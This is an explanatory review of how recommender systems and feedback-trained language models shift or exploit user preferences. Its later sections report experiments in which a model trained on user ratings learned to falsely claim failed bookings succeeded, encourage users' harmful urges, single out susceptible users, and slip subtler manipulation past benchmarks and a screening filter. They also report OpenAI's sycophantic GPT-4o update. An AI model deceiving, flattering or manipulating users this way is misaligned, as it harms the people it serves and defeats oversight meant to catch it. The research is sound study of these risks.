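Yet a much simpler rule did about as well. It recommended ten random articles, a third of the session, and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to suggest that a recommender could do nearly as well without tampering, and they find it worrying that repeated training still arrived at the tampering strategy. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side and polarise the user anyway.

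The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning that provably finds the best strategy in a problem this small. The experiment therefore shows that the best strategy in this simulation involves tampering. It does not show that a commercial system, with millions of articles and imperfect training, would find a similar one. The simulated users are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under certain conditions, recommendations have no direct long-run effect on these people's opinions.

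### Predicting a shift and penalising it

In these simulations, the researchers specified exactly how people change. A company doesn't know how its users change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose learning this from past interactions, so that a company can estimate, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change people.

Their model represents a person's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x$. As in matrix factorisation, the value of the item to the person is the dot product $x^{\top}u_t$. The chance that the person picks $x$ from the items on offer is proportional to

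$$P_{\text{feed}}(x)\,e^{\beta x^{\top}u_t}$$

where $P_{\text{feed}}(x)$ is that kind of item's share of the feed and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks what they like. With two equally common items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section.

Nobody can observe $u_t$, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. The network takes what a person was shown and what they chose, and outputs a range of likely preferences for the next step. The choice rule turns these into predicted choices, and training compares the predictions with what the person chose. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it pick a feed, draw a simulated choice, add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would change.

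The forecast still doesn't settle which shifts in preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues approach that question indirectly, by listing a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to do much harm and treating large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no shift, where people keep their initial preferences $u_0$. Another is the "natural" shift $u_t^{\text{nat}}$, the preferences people would develop if the feed were random, which stands in for life without a recommender.

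The distance from a safe shift is the engagement people show minus the value the same items would have had under the safe preferences. In the football example, commentary is at a distance of 12 − 5 = 7 from the viewer's initial tastes, and football is at a distance of 0. Penalising both distances amounts to maximising a weighted sum of three scores. With the equal weights used in the experiments, it is

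$$\sum_t \left(x_t^{\top}u_t + x_t^{\top}u_0 + x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{nat}}\right)$$

If a random feed would have left the viewer's tastes unchanged, football now scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and commentary 12 + 5 + 5 = 22, so the system stays with football. But a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If the acquired taste earned 2.5 per video instead of 1.5, commentary would win again in any run of more than 12 videos.

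The researchers tested this on simulated people whose preferences were points on a circle. These people tended to adopt tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy, an idea adapted from an economic model. They chose most predictably, and so engaged most, when their preferences lay in either of two regions of the circle. With a random feed, their preferences drifted towards the weaker of the two. The table shows the total value of the items people chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

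| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 by moving people towards preferences that produced more engagement. Judged by their initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The one-step recommender also moved people in that direction, though less strongly. In the football example, a short-sighted system never shifts the viewer's tastes, because shifting them requires accepting lower engagement first. But if the most engaging item available now also changes people, a short-sighted system will show it.

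With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21 by people's initial preferences but 5.28 by the preferences they held at the time, so it was partly serving preferences they no longer held. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below the 7.49 scored without the penalty, and also below what the one-step recommender scored without one. A loss that large would matter to a company that sells advertising.

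In a further test, the recommenders trained only on the network's forecasts instead of on the simulated people themselves. The penalty still raised the score by initial preferences, from −1.24 to 5.61. However, the forecasts were too high for the worst system, the unpenalised recommender. Its combined score on the three measures was forecast at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The forecasts still ranked it below the penalised one, but a company relying only on them would have underestimated the damage.

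The combined score is weak evidence that the penalty makes people better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that score. A high score shows that the training worked, but it is an assumption that staying close to these two baselines is good for anyone.

Other assumptions limit how far the results apply to real feeds. The method needs a rule for how people choose, which the researchers supplied. A moderately wrong rule had little effect on the estimates, but a less accurate one made them worse. The researchers also designed the environment so that the system would gain from manipulation, which may not be true elsewhere. In half of the histories used for training, the feed was random 80% of the time, which made the effects of a random feed unusually easy to learn. Few companies have much data from random feeds. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which reviews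 research on feedback in recommender systems, warns that modelling choices strongly affect the results of such simulations. Measuring how much real feeds change people requires experiments on their users.

### Whose preferences should count

Even a perfect forecast would not settle which version of a person the system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant must now override either her earlier wishes or her present ones. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could also soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would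 have been horrified.

The standard mathematical model for such problems, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a single reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. This adds the person's state of mind $\theta$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and moods. Every $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world:

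$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The same action can score differently depending on which of a person's preferences, present or future, are used to judge it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate that now. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want the system to show him nothing else, and to continue even if he later recovered. No strategy is best by both standards, so someone has to choose which one to use.

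Three simple choices are to judge each step by the person's preferences at that moment, by their preferences at the start, or by their preferences at the end (step $H$):

$$U_{\text{now}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}\qquad U_{\text{start}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}\qquad U_{\text{end}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

Recommenders trained on total engagement use roughly the first of these, since each click reflects the person's tastes when they clicked. This method gives commentary its 12 to 10 advantage. The first conspiracy video scores minus 100 points by Bob's original standard and each later one scores plus 100 by his new standard, so converting him produces a net gain from the third video on.

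The paper proves a general version of this result for cases with two possible states of mind, predictable consequences and a change that cannot be undone. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than is possible without it, then every optimal strategy influences the person when the horizon is long enough. The football example meets this condition because the average reward is 1.5 after the change and 1 without it. A short horizon does not always prevent influence, since a tactic such as clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the viewer's trust only later.

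Judging by final preferences gives the system even more reason to change them, although people often understand a decision better in hindsight. If the viewer ends up valuing all ten commentary clips at 1.5 each, changing the viewer's preferences scores 15, against 10 for leaving them alone, so the shift raises the score as soon as there is time to complete it. The viewer's initial dislike of the first three clips no longer lowers the score, because only the final preferences count. Training language models on ratings that people give after reading an answer creates a similar incentive.

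Judging a system by people's initial preferences apparently leaves it nothing to gain from giving them new ones, and in the football example this favours football by 10 to 5. But it also gives the system a reason to stop people's preferences from changing. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he starts to doubt. Asking him again every few months may not help, because a man who is still being fed conspiracy theories will probably say he wants more. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole societies, where a system tied to people's past preferences fits them less and less well as norms and circumstances change.

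A system that tries to satisfy a person's initial preferences can also have reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy, and never quite gets started. An assistant designed to satisfy that initial wish would motivate him to write. He would hate living as a poet and no longer want to be one, but the assistant would keep urging him on because of his original wish.

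Carroll and colleagues consider several other objectives. A system could evaluate outcomes by the preferences people would have developed without it, as the natural baseline of 2022 is meant to do. This allows for growth, but it rules out helping someone become better than they would have on their own, and Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry. A system could maximise satisfaction at each moment while leaving people's development exactly as it would have been, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves it unable to do anything. It could optimise only for the next step, which permits clickbait. Or its designers could pick one set of preferences as the correct one, but they would then have to defend that choice.

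The most cautious objective allows a strategy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, whatever state of mind they might reach. Among the strategies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for some states of mind without being made worse for others. This permits influence that the person would welcome in all of those states. It forbids turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would object beforehand, but it also forbids helping him if he already is one, because he would object to that too.

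Doing nothing always passes this test. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that the rule would therefore often recommend inaction, and that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would instead set limits on how a system may change someone. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very conservative, but conclude that if doing nothing is the only option that all of a person's selves would accept, designers should ask whether to build the system.

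It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a video feed. It could mean showing an empty page, a list in order of date or a random selection, and each would change people's tastes differently. A system's influence is the difference between its effect on people's tastes and the effect of whichever of these is chosen as the baseline, so whoever picks the baseline decides how much influence the system appears to have.

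A system cannot identify harmful influence from these numbers alone. Suppose the type B videos are piano lessons, which are dull for three weeks and then enjoyable. The engagement figures are the same as for the political commentary, and so is the score of 5 by the learner's original tastes. A penalty based on those tastes would be just as large for the lessons, even if the learner had signed up hoping to come to love the piano. To treat the two cases differently, a system needs to know which changes in themselves people would welcome, and the engagement figures don't include that information.

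## What experiments on live feeds show

A simulation can show that a recommender would gain by changing people's tastes, but only measurements on people can show whether real feeds do it. Three claims about feeds are easy to confuse. Feeds may show people things they would not endorse on reflection. They may change what people do, such as how long they watch or whom they follow. Or they may shift people's preferences, so that people would choose differently even from the same items. The evidence is strong that feeds change behaviour and mixed on whether they show people things they would not endorse. Very few studies have tested directly for preference shifts.

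### Watching more without wanting more

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan introduce the problem with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. A host who refills it treats the guest's behaviour as proof of what they want, an inference that would probably be right if the bowl had held salad.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, system 1 carries the user straight on to the next with probability $p$. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants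 more with probability $q$. For every item, the model also subtracts $W$, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

If the visit is worth making at all, these assumptions give the average length of a session, $L$, and its net value to the user, $U$:

$$L=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad U=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{W\,p}{1-p}$$

The first term of $L$ counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts those that system 1 added afterwards. Suppose a wanted item is worth 1.5 and the time it takes is worth 1.

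| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($q=0.9$, $p=0.5$) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to put down ($p=0.8$) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More rewarding ($q=12/13$) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

A company that measures only session length would rate the two redesigned feeds equally, though one is worth more than five times as much to the user. If the company raised $p$ to 0.9, a visit would last 19 items and be worth −4 to the user. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

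The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, so it can make the mistake without any wish to sell advertising. Users' tastes don't change in the model either, so people who regret their viewing may have had the same preferences all along.

### Tweets people wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter conducted with 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

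Overall, participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the ratings vary). But they liked its political tweets slightly less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 SD. If ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%.

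The content differed more than the ratings did. Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets in the engagement ranking expressed more anger, by 0.75 SD, and more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological feed. As in the model, people used the site for longer without valuing everything they saw.

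The audit was a snapshot, and people who must rate every tweet may react differently from people who scroll past most of them. Survey answers can also reflect what people would like to be true of themselves. When the researchers rebuilt the feed from those answers, it was less angry, partisan and hostile. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

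Replies may explain part of the gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 715 American X users reported their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and a language model labelled the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts they followed matched their own values fairly well (average rank correlation 0.30). The values that the ranking amplified correlated slightly negatively with their own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

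People's likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, but their replies agreed less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. Someone may reply to a post because it annoys them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a ranking trained this way would treat an argument as a sign of interest. However, the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

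### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The clearest evidence that a feed can change behaviour for weeks comes from a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these clips slightly higher for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one.

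The researchers compared 100,000 of these users (the boosted group) with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

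Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's recommendations was about 3.9% above its usual level, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% below. The categories that gained the most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos already tended to receive. The researchers conclude that the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it had too little evidence to correct the error. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender adjusted its estimates.

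On this account, exposure changed because the system discovered an existing taste. The data fit this reasonably well, but they do not rule out that the users themselves changed. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching within categories, but a stronger general appetite for short videos would produce much the same data. They found no increase in live-stream viewing, which runs outside the recommender, and this is some evidence against a general attachment to the app.

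If the boost worked only through the reminders, a reminder nearly doubled late-night use among the people who received one, which is a surprisingly large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds. The result needs replication on another platform. The researchers did not ask whether users were glad to have stayed up.

### What Netflix's recommendations add

People may also watch more because recommendations save them from searching through thousands of titles. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much viewing results from Netflix's recommendations. They fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers, who could choose among about 7,000 titles. The model scores titles for each viewer much as matrix factorisation does, and adds a bonus for titles recommended on the home page.

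The researchers then used the model to predict how engagement would change under other recommenders, which they did not try on subscribers. Engagement, here the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day, would fall by 4% with the matrix factorisation that Netflix used about ten years earlier, by 12% if everyone were recommended the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations.

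A separate randomised experiment tested the model. For five weeks, Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is good evidence that the model captures how recommendations affect choices over a few weeks, though the experiment made much smaller changes than replacing the whole recommender would.

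Recommending a title to an average Netflix user tripled the chance that they would watch it, but from a low base. Zielnicki and colleagues compared users who received a recommendation with average users who did not. About 51% of the difference in viewing arose because the recipients were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% because recommendations have more effect on the users Netflix targets. Only 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. This suggests that the system mostly helps people find titles that suit them, rather than persuading them to watch whatever it recommends.

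The study can't show where those tastes came from, because the model infers them from what each viewer has watched, and earlier recommendations influenced that. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. They expect better retention to reflect some benefit to subscribers, but make no precise claim about how much recommendations benefit them.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

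Researchers have turned to politics for direct evidence that a feed can change attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's help. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those that expressed at least four.

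The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven of reordering, and 1,256 people finished it. Piccardi and colleagues moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, and compared each group with its own control group. People who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but not in the final survey.

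The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the change in warmth lasted. It also measured how participants felt about people rather than how much they wanted to see hostile posts. The reordering had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

Longer experiments have mostly found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across three platforms for six months. On average, the new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. William Brady and colleagues ran custom feeds for 2,000 Bluesky users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), ranking by engagement increased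 moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. Users came to see their networks as more hostile, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people whose feed gave less weight to extreme posters enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively than those who stayed, and 11.7% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Party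 loyalty and hostility between parties did not change. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable opposite effect.

Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is turned off. A chronological feed therefore still reflects the algorithm's earlier influence, which makes it an imperfect baseline for studies such as the Twitter audit. But continuing to follow an account takes no effort, so it may show inertia rather than a new taste. The two sets of users had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, and may simply respond differently.

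### What a test for preference shifts would need

Outside researchers can rarely change a feed for long. A browser extension works only in the browser and can only reorder posts the platform has already sent. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) write in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that most work on feedback loops relies on simulations because of platform restrictions, short observation periods and poor reproducibility.

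Small samples are another obstacle. Without earlier measurements to make the comparison more precise, an experiment with two groups of 600 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 SD. Detecting 0.03 SD would take about 17,000 people in each group. Even a very large experiment can underestimate the effect, because a recommender learns from all its users together, so changes in one group's behaviour can alter the other group's feed.

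A direct test would have to separate a person's tastes from what the feed offers. In the example of football and political commentary, researchers could begin by showing everyone the same mixture of videos, including several commentary clips, and recording what they chose. This would identify people who already liked commentary but had seldom seen it. For the next six months, researchers would randomly assign each person either the ordinary feed or one that did not adapt to its users. Then everyone would get the same mixture again for several weeks.

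If the first group now chose more commentary from that mixture, its tastes would have shifted. If the groups differed only while their feeds differed, the feed would have changed only what people saw. The campaign experiment did not include this last step, because the two groups kept receiving different recommendations after the boost ended. Researchers would also need a log of every video each person was shown, including skipped ones, and surveys before and after the test asking which tastes people wanted to have. A platform already has the log and could run the whole test itself, but an outsider would need its cooperation for everything except the survey.

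## Language models trained on user approval

A chat assistant can learn from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as a video feed learns from clicks. A rating records only how an answer struck the user at that moment, though it can look like better evidence of what the user wants than a click, because the user stopped to judge the answer. Users may give a thumbs-up to flattery, or to an error they have no way of noticing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting the quirks of the people who give the ratings.

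### How ratings teach flattery and concealment

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Over many such conversations, the assistant words its reply in different ways. Most replies admit the failure, and disappointed users rate them poorly. A few are vague about it, and one happens to say that the flight is booked. The vague and false replies get better ratings, so training makes them more likely. The next round contains more of them, and training again favors the best-rated ones. After several rounds, the assistant may routinely lie about failed bookings.

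None of this requires the model to intend anything. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, and the ratings can't reflect what users didn't know. Flattery spreads in the same way wherever people give higher ratings to answers that take their side. Recommenders have a similar incentive to influence users, but an assistant can get higher ratings without changing anyone's lasting tastes.

### A simulated case history

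Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this process on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, scored its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and began the next round with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, resembles DPO but learns from individual ratings instead of paired comparisons.

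| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, which always failed | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
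| Politics | A question that revealed the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to hide it. Before this training, the model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice cases. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

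The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although the model's training had included no such reasoning. This is weak evidence about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer.

### Recognising the two users in a hundred

In those first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is realistic for booking errors that nobody can see, but not for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible and non-susceptible users. Each conversation came with notes, much like an assistant's memory, that described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only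 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while the rest rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. Compared with giving everyone honest advice, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by almost 6 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.1. That average gain is tiny, but training works on individual conversations, and in those with susceptible users, encouragement scores 5 points higher than honest advice.

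More generally, let $g$ be what encouragement gains with a susceptible user, $l$ what it loses with anyone else, and $p$ the probability that this user is susceptible. Encouragement raises the expected rating when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With these ratings, the threshold is 6/11, or about 55%. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts with a 2% probability that a user is susceptible needs evidence at least 59 times as common among susceptible users as among others to reach it. One hint in a message would rarely be that strong, but a stored character description can be. An assistant that uses a user model to fit its advice to a person can therefore also use it to identify whom it can safely mislead.

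A model can learn to target susceptible users even if its notes about them don't mention gullibility. In a follow-up, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes called people gullible, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with users described as vulnerable. In another version, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. A model that guesses imperfectly who is susceptible will therefore also harm some people who never rewarded the behaviour.

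### Why the tests and remedies fell short

This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users. If a developer read 100 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a susceptible user. Standard benchmarks are even worse at detecting it, because their questions don't include the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues tested their models on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Scores often didn't change even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

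The researchers then tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even when this made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. It improved the benchmark scores, though, so the model looked safer.

Filtering worked better but not reliably. Before training, GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from learning to claim false successes, but it learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking if the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter had explicit instructions that hiding errors from the user was deception, but it still missed these gentler tactics. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour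 from the borderline ones that remained.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real training does. The ratings came from a language model simulating a gullible patient, and nobody has measured what share of real users would reward manipulative replies. Some details were unrealistic by design. The booking tool never worked, and users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience of it, at least at first. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. Real users might give fainter cues and fewer ratings, which would make targeting harder to learn, but they also have long histories for a model to draw on.

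Paid annotators are a safer source of ratings in one respect. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

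OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

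Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none that could influence a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial over them and went ahead. Such trials measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the trial couldn't independently check training that used the same kind of signal.

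OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when metrics looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some users and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help detect flattery only if people came to regret it.

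OpenAI's account is useful because only the company could observe the process, but it is also an early self-assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the model trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

The usual explanation of sycophancy assumes that raters reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three public datasets of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was also for agreement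 with correct claims, which is the right response.

When people made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, HH-RLHF workers favoured it by 3.4, and Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like people who press a thumbs-up button, because they were ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that users' own ratings are the riskier source.

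Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, they trained copies of a small Llama model, half with schemes that favoured the value and half with schemes that favoured its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random ones gave mixed results.

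### What memory adds

Several groups have since tested the question about memory that OpenAI left open. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 American students, who each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

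Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
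| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a few notes about the user had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the whole conversation the notes were drawn from. This may be partly because the notes came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user, because unrelated chats of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. The researchers wrote their own simple memory system, so the figures don't measure the effect of memory in ChatGPT or Gemini's app. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

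Jain and colleagues also studied a subtler form of sycophancy, in which a model slants an explanation towards the user's outlook. This depends on the model inferring that outlook. They asked two models to explain American policy issues. Having the chat history made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it had failed to infer them.

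### How notes lose the correction

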